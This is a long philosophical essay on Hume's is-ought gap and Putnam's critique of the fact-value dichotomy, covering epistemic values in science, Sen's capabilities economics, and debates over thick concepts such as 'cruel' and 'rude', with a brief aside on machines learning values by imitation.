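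Critics have attacked almost every step. Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive ‘ought’ from ‘is’*, examined the last two. The standard reply is that Searle assumes, somewhere between the second step and the fifth, that people ought to keep their promises. One of Hume's Frenchmen who accepts a challenge to a duel has, under the code of honour, undertaken an obligation to shoot at his friend. We can report that he has this obligation, and that according to the code he ought to shoot, without believing that he really ought to. If Searle's conclusion means only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising, it states a fact about a custom. If it means that Jones really ought to pay, Searle needs the premise that people ought to do what this custom requires. Such a premise is moral whether it is plausible, as with promising, or implausible, as with duelling.

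Searle himself discussed the case of the anthropologist. A defender can say that most of us do not talk about promises in that detached way. Someone who sincerely says in her own voice that Jones promised already accepts that promises bind. But then the second step is not purely factual, and the argument moves from "is" to "ought" as soon as she describes Jones's words as a promise. *The Varieties of Normativity* also objects that the "ought" in Searle's conclusion is a humble one, very different from the "ought" that has occupied moral philosophers.

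### Form and content

Putnam thought that Hume's law was not a claim about logical form. A claim about form, such as "You cannot infer 'p and q' from 'p or q'", can be checked without knowing what p and q stand for. If Hume's law were a claim of this kind, it would forbid inferring "You ought to do this" from "For you to do this is good, and for you to refrain is bad", because the premise does not contain "ought". Almost everyone who accepts the law allows this inference, on the grounds that the premise is already an "ought" statement. Putnam replied that this supported his point, because they recognize it as an "ought" statement by understanding what "good" and "bad" mean, not by looking at its form.

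His example also exposes a limit of the formal repairs. Pigden's theorem applies to "good" and "ought" as much as to "tea" and "ought", so we cannot logically derive one from the other without a premise that connects them. Yet nobody concludes that goodness and duty are fundamentally separate. Russell classifies a sentence by whether its truth depends on which worlds are satisfactory, and she counts it as an advantage that this approach needs no list of moral words. But applying her test to "Refraining is bad" requires deciding whether its truth depends on which worlds are satisfactory, and that again requires understanding what "bad" means.

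Putnam concluded that Hume's real ground for separating "ought" from "is" was his theory of what a matter of fact is. Pigden holds that Hume was making a point about deduction in his paragraph on "is" and "ought", and that this point is largely independent of that theory. Each can cite part of the paragraph. Hume asked how "ought" can be "a deduction" from something so different, which favours Pigden. But Hume ended by claiming that attention to this point would show that reason does not perceive the distinction between vice and virtue. This does not follow from a point about deduction, since Hume believed that we also reason from experience, and a rationalist could say that we grasp some moral truths without deducing them from anything. Hume was therefore relying on his earlier arguments for at least that last claim.

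### What a barrier would show

If some version of Hume's law is true, anyone who argues from facts to a moral verdict must rely on a premise that links the two, and others can ask why they should accept that premise. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) applies this to machines that learn values by copying people. The fact that few people tell the truth does not imply that lying is ethical. We could add the premise that machines ought to have our values, but the paper points out that people do not want machines to copy everything they see other people do.

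Even if logic alone cannot take us from "is" to "ought", there may still be moral facts. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, notes that logic alone does not let us infer "There is a hedgehog in the garden" from "There is an *Erinaceus europaeus* in the garden". We need the further premise that these are the same animal. Nobody concludes from this that hedgehogs do not exist or that they are something beyond the natural world. Two terms can also refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. People had to discover that water is H2O, and logic does not rule out a similar discovery that wrongness is some property we already describe in other words. Hume's own definition of virtue as whatever pleases a suitable spectator is a linking premise of this kind.

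Some philosophers have thought that Hume's law supports noncognitivism, because the best explanation of the gap is that moral sentences do not state facts. Pigden, an error theorist with no stake in defending moral facts, answers that the gap has a simpler explanation: no valid argument introduces a new term except vacuously. He admits that noncognitivists would have a better case if the gap depended on something peculiar to the word "ought". But Russell's theorem also covers statements about the future. Weather records do not entail that it will rain in Edinburgh tomorrow, yet a forecast of rain is still true or false and does not merely express a feeling. To get from Hume's law to the denial of moral facts, a philosopher would also have to show that no premise linking facts to duties is true, which logic cannot do.

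## Putnam's argument against the fact-value dichotomy

Putnam thought that the philosophers who denied moral facts had relied on a theory of what a fact is, and that nobody had ever made the theory work. He traced it from Hume to the logical positivists. Every version, he argued, either excluded a good deal of science or no longer gave a reason to exclude ethics. His argument runs roughly as follows:

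1. According to the fact-value dichotomy, only factual judgements can be objectively true or justified. Its defenders therefore need an account of facts that includes science and excludes ethics.
2. Hume took a fact to be something we can have a sense impression of. This excludes wrongness, but it also excludes causes and atoms.
3. The positivists started from a similar account. To make room for modern physics they loosened it, until they required only that a theory as a whole help us to predict experience.
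4. They still had to separate the parts of a theory that state facts from the parts that are true by convention. Quine showed that nobody can do this for every statement.
5. They were then left without a clear notion of fact to contrast with value.
6. Scientists rely on values when they choose between theories, and many ordinary words, such as "cruel", describe and evaluate at once.
7. So the dichotomy fails.

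### Distinctions and dichotomies

Putnam opposed a dichotomy between facts and values, which sorts every judgement into one of two classes and assumes that the members of each class share some essential property. He took this objection from the American pragmatist John Dewey, who called such dichotomies "dualisms". Putnam did not object to distinguishing facts from values for a particular purpose.

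Putnam's model was the difference between analytic and synthetic truths. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, because it is true just because of what the words mean. "Robins have feathers" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on what robins are like. But "7 + 5 = 12" is hard to classify. Kant called it synthetic and the positivists called it analytic, and neither considered that it might be unlike both of the other examples. The positivists then asked the same question about every statement in physics, including the conservation of energy. Physicists accept that principle partly because of experiments and partly because it makes for an elegant theory, so neither label fits. Quine compared our beliefs to a grey fabric, "black with fact and white with convention", and said he could find no purely black or white threads in it.

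Putnam thought that Quine at first went too far in denying any difference between the sentence about bachelors and the one about robins. There is a difference, but it does not apply everywhere and it solves no philosophical problems. Putnam said the same about values. We can pick out a class of ethical judgements by listing a dozen or so words such as "ought", "wrong" and "virtue". But it doesn't follow that all other judgements, such as those about robins, prime numbers or electrons, have something in common, or that only they can be justified.

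In *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, Bergström (2002) lists five theses that Putnam might have been attacking in his writings of the 1980s and early 1990s. He defends two of them: that no statement is both factual and evaluative, and that purely factual statements never entail purely evaluative ones. "Bill Clinton is a good president" looks like a counterexample to the first, since it implies that Clinton is a president. Bergström replies that any statement with evaluative content counts as evaluative. This separates the two classes only by definition, and it leaves open whether evaluative statements can be true. Bergström says that the dichotomy need not settle that question, but it was the main question for Putnam, so the two disagree less than it seems.

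### The search for a notion of fact

Hume thought that an idea can represent something only by resembling it. We can picture an apple or imagine its taste, but we cannot picture virtue, so he concluded that there was no matter of fact for the idea of virtue to represent, only a feeling. Putnam considered this a reasonable conclusion for anyone who accepted Hume's theory of ideas.

But Hume's test also rules out causation, since we have no impression of one billiard ball *making* another move. Putnam noted that many philosophers accept Hume's argument about ethics but reject the identical argument about causes. A consistent follower of Hume could accept both arguments. He could say that "smoking causes cancer" reports a regular sequence of events, to which we add a feeling of necessity, and that "ingratitude is wrong" reports what usually arouses disapproval, to which we add the disapproval.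 Each statement would then have a factual part and an added part, so the test would not separate science from ethics.

The positivists argued more simply that observation can verify scientific statements but not value judgements. Putnam, in *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, called this naive, because it assumes that each scientific statement has its own method of verification. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not where Newton's theory implied it should be. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another unknown planet, but there was none, and the theory was wrong. In both cases, they could not tell from the observation alone which statement to give up.

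Carnap's requirements changed as he tried to accommodate physics. In 1928 he held that we can translate every factual statement into statements about a person's sense experiences. In 1936 he relaxed this a little, so that a term needed only a limited kind of link to observation. The new rule admitted "soluble", since we can put sugar in water and watch it dissolve. It excluded "electron" and even "bacterium", because Carnap did not count things seen only through a microscope as observable. Yet nearly all physicists had believed in atoms since Jean Perrin's experiments of 1909, and the positivists admired physics too much to call it nonsense. In 1938 Carnap accepted that physicists use "electron" without defining it in terms of observation. He now required only that the theory containing the word help us predict our experiences better than we could without it.

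After this change, factual content belonged to whole theories. Deriving predictions from a theory also requires mathematics, which the positivists regarded as analytic and therefore without factual content. So to identify what was factual in science, they first had to separate out what was analytic, and Quine's attack persuaded most philosophers that they could not. The economist and philosopher Vivian Walsh extended Quine's image of theories as black with fact and white with convention. He wrote that if a theory can be both, then for all the positivists could tell, it might also be red with values.

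Putnam added that the positivists' criterion refutes itself. "Cognitively meaningful" is not a term of observation, physics or logic, so by their own standard it has no place in meaningful language. A positivist who replied that the criterion was a proposal about how we should use language would have to defend the word "should", presumably by appealing to values such as clarity. Angelides (2004), in *The Last Collapse?*, complains that Putnam overlooks several motives behind the positivist movement. Angelides may be right, but even good motives would not stop the criterion from refuting itself.

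A more serious problem is that the failure of two accounts of facts does not show that every account will fail. In 1977 Gilbert Harman suggested a different test, roughly whether we need to assume something to explain what we observe. We need electrons to explain a track in a cloud chamber. To explain why people condemn the partner who sold the merchant's secrets, we seem to need only what he did and how people tend to react, not the further fact that he did wrong. This test does not depend on sense impressions or analytic truth, so neither Quine's attack nor the history of physics undermines it. Putnam's best answer is that we have to judge which explanation is the most reasonable, and it is not obvious that reasonableness would pass the test either, since we can explain why physicists call a theory reasonable by describing their training and tastes. His case therefore depends mainly on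 the values that scientists use.

### Values in science

In 1922 the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead published a rival to Einstein's theory of gravitation. Both theories agreed with special relativity, and both predicted the bending of light by gravity and Mercury's observed orbit. According to Putnam, physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's some fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them. Putnam thought they must have relied instead on their sense of which theory was simpler and more plausible.

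The philosopher of science Karl Popper had hoped to do without such judgements. Scientists, he held, should test every theory that makes risky predictions and keep those that survive. But nobody has time to test them all. Jacob Bronowski once told Popper that he would not say this if as many crazy theories crossed his desk as crossed Bronowski's. Carnap looked for an algorithm that would choose between hypotheses, but never got beyond very simple cases. Putnam concluded that epistemic values, such as simplicity and coherence, are indispensable. His argument is:

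1. To call a theory simple, coherent or plausible is to make a value judgement.
2. Scientists cannot justify their theories without such judgements.
3. If no value judgement can be justified, neither can any scientific theory.
4. Some scientific theories are justified.
5. So some value judgements can be justified.

This is the strongest part of Putnam's case, because a defender of the dichotomy will not want to deny the fourth premise. He could instead attack the first by saying that simplicity is just a sign of truth, as dark clouds are a sign of rain, and that reading signs involves no evaluation. But as Roderick Firth, who proposed the ideal observer theory, observed in 1981, we can't test whether simplicity is a sign of truth without relying on epistemic values. We can check the clouds by waiting to see whether it rains. To check simplicity, we would need a list of theories that turned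 out to be true, and we could draw up that list only by deciding which records to trust and which accounts of the evidence were the most coherent. Putnam admitted that justifying epistemic values this way is circular but thought the justification good enough for most of us.

The conclusion is only that *some* value judgements can be justified. A critic can accept that and still deny that any ethical judgement can be. He would be conceding a lot, since he could no longer claim that values as such are beyond argument, but he would keep the claim that matters most to the dispute about the partner. Putnam answered that the usual arguments against ethics work just as well against epistemic values. People object that we have no sense organ for detecting goodness, but we have none for detecting simplicity either. Cultures disagree about right and wrong, but they also disagree about which beliefs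 are plausible.

Firth was right that we cannot test our epistemic values from outside, but they lead to predictions that can fail in ways nearly everyone will notice. It is less clear that ethical values do. Engineers who choose bad theories build bridges that fall down, and people with very different ideas about simplicity can all see that a bridge has fallen. But a society with a cruel custom may last for centuries, and most of its members may see nothing wrong. We can observe that the custom's victims suffer, but someone has to judge that their suffering counts against the custom, and that is the kind of judgement in dispute.

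A critic might also say that epistemic values are objective because, unlike ethical values, they help us to describe the world. Putnam replied that objectivity does not require describing any objects. "There is no largest prime number" is as objective as anything could be. Some philosophers say that it describes abstract objects, but these are not supposed to affect anything, and Putnam asked whether mathematics would work any less well if they stopped existing. The example shows that a statement can be correct without describing a part of the world, but not that ethical statements are correct in this way. Mathematicians also have proofs, which settle most of their disagreements.

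### Williams's absolute conception

Putnam thought that defenders of the dichotomy turned to metaphysics once the positivists' arguments had failed. The most sophisticated of them was the British philosopher Bernard Williams. He imagined the description of the world that scientists would eventually agree on if they kept inquiring indefinitely. He called it the absolute conception of the world because it would not depend on any observer's perspective, and he expected it to use only the vocabulary of a perfected physics. It would not include "Grass is green", since colours depend on how creatures like us see. Williams accepted that grass is green and that a statement such as "Peter is cruel" can be true, but he denied that such statements are true absolutely. He thought ethical statements are true only relative to "some social world or other".

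Putnam first replied that Williams's distinction did not support the dichotomy, because it separated physics from nearly everything else people say. Walsh pointed out that economists have to know why customers rejected a certain shade of green, or what a drought did to the grasslands, and that Williams's distinction groups these facts with moral judgements.

Putnam's second reply was that Williams admitted that it seems impossible to explain in absolute terms how a thought can be about anything. If nothing were really the case except what can be stated in absolute terms, it would not really be the case that anyone had thoughts. Putnam called this absurd. But it is absurd only if "not absolute" means "not real", and Williams could say that people do have thoughts, although physicists would not mention them.

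The first reply succeeds against anyone who cites Williams to argue that values are less real than ordinary facts. But it gives ethics little support, because the truths that Williams did not count as absolute differ in many ways. For example, people with normal eyesight agree that grass is green, but Clara and Pierre may know all the same facts and still disagree about the minister.

### Different kinds of truth

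Putnam also came to think that truth is not the same thing in every subject. On this view, an empirical statement is true if it corresponds to the facts, while the truth of an ethical statement depends on whether people could be justified in asserting it. In *Putnam's Alethic Pluralism and the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, Salis argues that this brings back the division Putnam had rejected. To know which kind of truth applies to "The frog is on the log" and which to "The death penalty is wrong", we must first sort statements into factual and non-factual ones. We cannot do this if facts and values are always entangled, but if they are not, Salis says, Putnam refuted only a metaphysical theory that nobody held.

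Putnam wrote in 2012 that he had never denied the use of "a distinction between descriptions and evaluations". Salis thinks Putnam asserted this without arguing for it, but an argument is available. Values affect whether we are justified in believing that the frog is on the log, for instance when we decide whether to trust a witness, but not whether the frog is there. So the argument from epistemic values leaves plenty of statements whose *content* is purely factual, even though nobody can justify them without relying on values. Words that both describe and evaluate raise a separate issue, but not every sentence contains them. As for the charge that nobody held the theory, Robbins thought there was no room for argument about values, and economists listened to him.

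Putnam treated ethical statements differently from some factual ones. He thought it might be true that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials even if nobody could ever verify it, but that no solution to a human problem could be good if human beings were in principle unable to recognise it as good. This difference does not divide facts from values, because he thought that some factual truths, such as those about the chairs in a room, can also be verified if conditions are good enough. His view ties ethical truth to what people can recognise, much as Hume's definition tied virtue to a spectator's approval.

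### Inquiry in place of guaranteed agreement

Hume had expected informed and impartial people to agree because their feelings were alike. Putnam replaced this expectation with a method from Dewey. People should treat every conclusion as open to correction, try out different solutions where they can, and study the results of other people's attempts where they cannot. Everyone must be free to object. Putnam thought we had learned these rules from experience. Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, had argued that other ways of settling opinion, such as clinging to a belief or deferring to an authority, fail in the long run.

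Dewey thought that the method applied to choosing goals as well as means, because people often discover while solving a problem that they have to change their goals. He also distinguished what people value from what is valuable, which is what they still have good reason to value after criticism. Suppose that Clara wants her country to be as rich as possible and approves of the minister who cleared the fishing villages to build the harbours. She might visit the families he moved, look at a port that grew without evictions, and conclude that national income was not all she cared about. She would not have derived an "ought" from an "is", because she already had other values to draw on. Putnam thought that we always have some values to begin with, as Clara does, so we never have to infer our first value judgement from facts alone.

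Some of Putnam's students told him that faith in observation and discussion was just "another form of fundamentalism", though he suspected that they had not met many fundamentalists. Faerna (2008) gives a better version of the worry in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*. If we can justify our values only by using them, the justification will satisfy people who already share them, but it is unclear what happens when two communities have different values. Putnam recommended cooperative, democratic discussion, but Faerna asks whether this does more than restate the values of a democratic community.

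Faerna compares Putnam with Charles Stevenson, an American noncognitivist who distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Stevenson thought that most moral disputes involve both, and that people should settle the factual part first. He accepted that people who agree on all the facts may still have opposed attitudes, and that they can then only try to persuade each other. Faerna finds it hard to see how Putnam's view would lead to a different result in such a case.

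Putnam said that we should never declare a dispute beyond reason, because further discussion is always possible. He did not promise that every dispute would end. His advice is sensible, but it does not tell us what to say if Clara and Pierre follow it for years and still disagree. Putnam could say that there is no right answer about the minister, or that there is one and either Clara or Pierre has failed to recognise it. If he says the second, he needs a way to tell which of them has failed. Hume had the same difficulty with people whose feelings he thought unsound. According to Stevenson, Dewey avoided the problem by assuming that reasonable people would not end up with opposed attitudes. If so, Dewey also relied on an assumption of convergence. Putnam needs a weaker one, that inquiry leads people to the same answer on some moral questions, and he has to defend it question by question.

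### Sen's economics and Dasgupta's objection

Putnam chose economics to show that the dichotomy had done harm. In 1920 Arthur Pigou had argued for some redistribution of wealth on the ground that an extra sum of money does more for the poor than for the rich. In Putnam's example, a thousand dollars means almost nothing to Bill Gates and a great deal to someone about to become homeless. In the 1930s Robbins persuaded his colleagues that such comparisons between people are meaningless. Economists then looked for a standard that involved no values, and settled on Pareto optimality. A situation is Pareto optimal if no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This standard gives a government very little guidance, since almost every policy harms somebody. Putnam remarked that even the defeat of Nazi Germany would not count as an improvement, because it left Hitler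 worse off. The standard is also not free of values if economists adopt it because they think that everyone's welfare matters equally.

Sen proposed that economists should assess people's capabilities, meaning their freedom to do and be things they have reason to value, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. Income is a poor guide to capabilities. Sen reported that men in China and in the Indian state of Kerala, though much poorer than African American men, were more likely to reach old age. Putnam argued that nobody can describe capabilities without evaluating, because terms such as "well nourished", "premature mortality" and "self-respect" both describe and evaluate.

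The economist Partha Dasgupta disagreed with this picture of his profession. In *What Do Economists Analyze and Why* (2005), he used the history of development economics to argue that economists debating social policy write as though they agree about values and differ about facts. He wrote that Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson had established "the ethical foundations of the subject" more than five decades earlier (quoted in *A Response to Dasgupta*, 2007). Putnam and Walsh replied in *Facts, Theories, Values and Destitution in the Works of Sir Partha Dasgupta* (2007) that Bergson and Samuelson had been trying to help economists avoid ethical commitments altogether. Putnam and Walsh also thought that Dasgupta's attempt to keep values out obscured the importance of his own work on poverty.

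Each side is partly right about Bergson and Samuelson, who used a formula that ranks possible states of society by whatever ethical view someone supplies. The formula has a place for values, as Dasgupta said, but economists can use it without defending any. That doesn't show that their descriptions are neutral, even if they mostly argue about facts. They may do so because they already share many values, and people seldom notice assumptions that nobody around them questions.

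Putnam's claim about those descriptions is stronger for some terms than for others. The German sociologist Max Weber had held that a social scientist chooses his questions according to his values but must not let them determine the answers. Putnam agreed, but thought Weber had overlooked the values contained in the words used to state the answers. Weber's position holds up fairly well for "premature mortality". A statistician can define it as death before seventy, and someone who would have chosen sixty can still check her count. "Self-respect" is much harder to treat this way. Before researchers can count the people who have it, they must decide when a low opinion of oneself is modesty and when it is a sign that someone has learned to expect too little.

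## Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Self-respect", "generous", "rude", "brave" and "betrayed" all express what Bernard Williams named thick concepts in 1985. Putnam's usual example was "cruel". If a mother asks what her son's new teacher is like and hears that he is very cruel, she has heard a criticism of him both as a teacher and as a man. It would be baffling to call him "a very cruel person and a good man" without further explanation. But a historian who writes that a regime's cruelties provoked several rebellions seems to be explaining events, not passing judgement. Putnam concluded that "cruel" does not fit the supposed division between facts and values.

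This is too quick, because a word can do two jobs and still have two parts. "Widow" tells us both that a woman was married and that her husband has died. A defender of the dichotomy can say that "cruel" likewise combines a neutral description with a separate condemnation. To rule this out, Putnam needs a longer argument:

1. Nobody can use "cruel" competently without grasping its evaluative point, which is roughly what people have against cruelty.
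2. No neutral description picks out the same cases as "cruel".
3. If the description and the evaluation were separate parts, someone could learn the description by itself and use it to pick out the cases.
4. So the description and the evaluation are not separate parts.

Someone can grasp the point of "cruel" without disliking cruelty. Putnam allowed that a person may know an act is cruel, or even evil, and have no wish to refrain from it. He held only that such a person must once have shared the outlook from which cruelty matters, and must still be able to imagine holding it.

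### Pain without cruelty and cruelty without pain

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgements prescribe actions, thought that we can always avoid the word "cruel". We can say that an act made someone suffer deeply and add that there was nothing wrong with it. This suggests that "cruel" means "causing deep suffering" plus a condemnation.

Putnam answered with two cases to show that being cruel is different from causing great pain. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused their patients terrible pain, but they were not normally cruel. And deliberately corrupting a gifted young person to stop him or her from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain.

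Hare could reply that the young person suffers a great loss, since his phrase was "suffer deeply", not "feel great pain". Putnam had anticipated this reply and pointed out that "suffering" does not just mean pain and "deep" does not just mean "a lot of". If we stretch the phrase to cover the ruined talent, it is no longer neutral, because calling the talent a loss implies that it was worth having.

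Other repairs have the same problem. Suppose we define cruelty as causing pain on purpose. This excludes the surgeon, who only foresees the pain, but it also excludes a jailer who lets his prisoners freeze because he can't be bothered to fetch blankets. We could also count pain that the agent could easily have prevented. That includes the jailer, but also a coach who puts her team through a hard training session. We can exclude the coach by adding that the pain must serve no good purpose, but "good" is itself an evaluative word.

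Still, these cases refute only particular definitions, and there may be a better one that nobody has thought of. Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, adds that we should expect most words to lack an exact definition, because people introduce a new word only when existing words can't express what they mean. It is hard to define "chair" without including some stools, but nobody infers that the word is partly evaluative. The failure to define "cruel" counts against the dichotomy only if the word's evaluative content causes that failure.

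### McDowell's outsider

The philosopher John McDowell tried to show that it is. He imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not understand what the members see in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. If we could split the concept into an evaluation and a neutral description that covers the same cases, the outsider could learn to apply it to new cases without understanding the evaluation.
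2. The outsider could not do this.
3. So we cannot split the concept in this way.

Suppose the outsider is trying to learn "cruel" from examples. A boy pulls the legs off a spider, a jailer withholds a prisoner's letters, and a man tells his dying wife that he never loved her. These acts are cruel. A surgeon who cuts off a leg is not cruel, and neither is a doctor who tells a patient that he is dying. The outsider looks for a feature that only the cruel acts share. It can't be physical injury, because the jailer injures nobody, or deceit, because the husband may be telling the truth. Someone who understands what is objectionable about these acts can easily judge the case of the gifted young person, but the outsider has no idea whether it counts as cruel.

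This argument relies on what philosophers call shapelessness, the claim that cruel acts have no real similarity that anyone could state without evaluating them. This is stronger than the claim that we cannot define "cruel". Samples of water had something in common long before anyone knew that water is H2O, and a chemist who had never been thirsty could have detected it. If cruelty is shapeless, cruel acts have no such feature to discover. That would also matter to anyone hoping to teach the concept to a machine.

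The claim that the outsider must fail is hard to test. Williams, who used a version of the argument, conceded that an observer can predict how a community will apply a word without sharing its values, as long as he imagines what the word is for. This is reasonable, since anthropologists do it. But whenever an outsider succeeds, a defender of McDowell can say that the outsider must have imagined the evaluation.

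Millgram objects that the argument would prove little even if the outsider did fail. People need a liver to notice facts, but this does not threaten the distinction between facts and livers. Similarly, even if people need a certain evaluative outlook to notice certain facts, it does not follow that those facts are partly values.

Sentimentalists can accept shapelessness too. Puns, pratfalls and impressions of politicians probably have nothing in common except that they amuse us, and cruel acts may have nothing in common except how we feel about them. Hume came close to saying this when he described the crime of ingratitude as a combination of circumstances that arouses blame. If he was right, McDowell has refuted only those who think that we first identify cruelty neutrally and then condemn it. Hume could say that we discover what the jailer did by reason, but need feeling to class it with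 what the boy did to the spider.

### Whether "rude" and "cruel" evaluate at all

Some defenders of the dichotomy reply that thick words are ordinary descriptions. Hare argued this about "rude", using a story from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. A boy spat in a classmate's face, and the classmate quietly hit him. When the teacher objected that hitting him was rude, the classmate turned to the boy with a grin and said, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Hare concluded that someone can agree that an act was rude without thinking any worse of it. His argument depends on a motivational requirement, that anyone who sincerely applies an evaluative word must be moved to approve or disapprove, and the classmate was plainly not moved to disapprove of what he had done.

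Elizabeth Anderson, whom Putnam quotes, rejects the requirement. Boredom, weakness, apathy and despair can all stop people from wanting what they judge to be good, and one purpose of value judgements is to point out when our motives fall short in this way. A man too depressed to visit a sick friend may sincerely judge that he ought to go, and despise himself for staying at home. The requirement would also exclude "wrong" from the evaluative words, since people sometimes admit with a grin that what they did was wrong. Anderson's objection is equally a problem for Hume's argument from motivation, which relies on a similar premise.

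Putnam added that the boy may have thought that rudeness counted against his act but that his classmate deserved it. People have a reason to say that it is sometimes right to be rude, but not that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant, because rudeness needs an excuse. Hare could answer that rudeness needs an excuse because most people dislike it, whatever the word "rude" means. The restaurant example therefore shows that "rude" usually comes with a criticism, but not that the criticism is part of its meaning.

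In 1958 the British philosopher Philippa Foot used the word "rude" against Hare, to show that one can derive an evaluation from a fact. She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. Her critics reply that, by the same reasoning, a dance that is an overt sexual display is lewd, and a lewd dance is bad in some way. But many people can see that a dance is an overt sexual display and find nothing bad in it, without contradicting themselves. So either the description does not guarantee that the dance is lewd, or a dance can be lewd without being bad. Critics can raise the same objection about "rude", although fewer people will want to.

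J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, asked how the "natural fact" that an act is deliberate cruelty, such as causing pain just for fun, could be linked to the further fact that it is wrong. He thought any such link would be too strange to believe in. Putnam objected that Mackie had failed to see that applying the word "cruel" already takes evaluation. In the same way, someone who thinks that "brave" means "not afraid to risk life and limb" cannot tell bravery from foolhardiness, as Socrates kept pointing out. Putnam was probably right about the word, but Mackie's argument does not depend on it. "Causing pain just for fun" describes some cruel acts in fairly neutral terms, and Mackie can ask how the wrongness is linked to that.

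### Separating the parts without a neutral equivalent

Putnam and McDowell both assumed that if "cruel" has a separate descriptive part, that part must cover exactly the same cases as the whole word. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) reject this assumption. In their analysis, the descriptive part gives only a general type of feature, and the evaluation settles the rest. To call a distribution of goods just, for example, is roughly to say three things about it:

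- It is good.
- It has certain features, which the word leaves unspecified, that concern how it shares things out.
- Those features make any distribution that has them good.

An outsider who knows this can tell that the word applies only to distributions. But she cannot tell which distributions are just until she knows which features make them good, or at least which features the speakers think do. For words such as "courageous", Elstein and Hurka add a further evaluation, though their analysis still uses only thin evaluative ideas. A courageous act is good because the agent accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, so we have to know which goals are good even to say what type of act it is.

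The same pattern accounts for Putnam's cases. Suppose that a cruel act is one that is bad because of certain unspecified features of the harm it does and of the agent's attitude to that harm. The surgeon causes pain, but nothing about the pain or his attitude to it makes the operation bad. The person who corrupts the young victim causes no pain, but the harm and the intention behind it make the act bad. On this analysis, no neutral description picks out the same cases as "cruel", but the word still has separate descriptive and evaluative parts, so Putnam's conclusion does not follow.

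This defence saves the dichotomy only as a theory of how meanings combine. If the evaluation helps determine which acts are cruel, the historian cannot establish by neutral inquiry alone that the regime was cruel, and part of what she writes is a value judgement. Robbins would then have to say that there is no room for argument about part of her explanation of the rebellions, a result Putnam would have been content with.

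Simon Blackburn argues that we need to separate description from evaluation in order to criticise some uses of these words. Some men, he says, call women "cute" because they admire an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To criticise them, we need to be able to say that they are responding to this kind of appearance and that it does not deserve admiration. Blackburn thinks we could not say this if the description and the admiration were inseparable. But people who consider them inseparable can still agree that "cute" always has something to do with looking childlike, and deny that anything of that sort makes a grown woman admirable.

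### Muting the evaluation

Hare had a simpler way to find the descriptive part of a thick word. He used the word and cancelled the evaluation. We can call an act courageous and add that we do not mean to condone it. Millgram turns this into a general method by introducing, for any thick word, a starred version that keeps only the description, so that "courageous*" applies to whatever "courageous" describes.

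Millgram says that critics of the dichotomy have assumed, without arguing for it, that nobody could understand "courageous*" without first understanding "courageous". He argues that one word can come from another without depending on it. Nobody could understand "hat-rack" without knowing what a hat is, but programmers learn what debugging is without thinking about insects.

Millgram admits that the starred words have "an awfully fishy look". The suspicion is justified if we can decide whether a new act is courageous* only by asking whether it is courageous and then withholding the praise, because we would still be relying on the evaluation to classify the act. But he needs only to show a gap in the argument. Everyone agrees that we use thick concepts, while the claim that facts and values are inseparable is highly controversial, and he thinks nobody has supplied the steps that lead from one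 to the other. He believes that the dichotomy fails on other grounds, and is sympathetic to Iris Murdoch's view that it rests on a mistaken picture of moral psychology.

In an earlier book, *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam tried to supply some of the missing steps. He imagined a people called the super-Benthamites, whose values are so different from ours that they gradually come to describe almost every human situation in different words. Eventually, he argued, we would disagree with them about the facts as well as about values. Millgram replies that both descriptions could be true, since each people might notice facts that the other considers unimportant.

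Putnam answered that we could not rationally accept the super-Benthamites' description as adequate, even if it contained no false statements. This bears on the facts only if truth is a matter of what it would be rational to accept, as Putnam then believed. Rosiak-Zięba (2018), in *On Entanglement of Fact and Value in the Views of Hilary Putnam*, points out that he later distanced himself from this theory. She also argues that if standards of rational belief tie description to evaluation, they do so for "photon" as much as for "cruel". The values involved would then be epistemic, and thick moral words would add nothing to the case against the dichotomy. To avoid this, Putnam has to rely on a special feature of "cruel", that its moral point helps determine what it applies to.

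### Whether the evaluation is part of the meaning

Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on thick concepts, thinks that speakers convey an evaluation when they use such words, but that the evaluation is not part of what the words mean. Much of his evidence comes from words that people dislike. Those who reject traditional sexual morality are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she is *not* chaste, or even to ask whether she is. This would be surprising if approval were an ordinary part of the meaning of "chaste", since people who do not believe in witches are happy to say that their aunt is not a witch.

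Väyrynen explains the reluctance by what speakers know about one another. Everyone knows that people who use "chaste" generally approve of chastity, so listeners assume this approval whether a speaker says that someone is chaste, denies it or asks about it. But a speaker can make it clear that she does not share the usual attitude. For example, someone who enjoyed a carnival but felt that something was missing might complain that it wasn't lewd and hope that it will be next year.

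Brent Kyle explains the same reluctance while keeping the view that praise is part of the meaning of "chaste". On his account, if we think that sexual restraint doesn't deserve praise, we should conclude that nobody is chaste. Asking whether Isolde is chaste would suggest that she might be, and saying that she isn't would suggest that she is *unchaste*, which sounds like a criticism. This account is possible, but it needs separate explanations for the question and the denial, and neither explains the remark about the carnival.

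If Väyrynen is right, thick words do not threaten the dichotomy. On his view, it sounds odd to call someone a cruel person and a good man because listeners expect anyone who says "cruel" to be condemning him. But Väyrynen still has to say what "cruel" means, and he agrees that thick words rarely have neutral paraphrases. He suggests that this may be because they depend on context. For example, how offensive a remark must be to count as rude may vary between settings.

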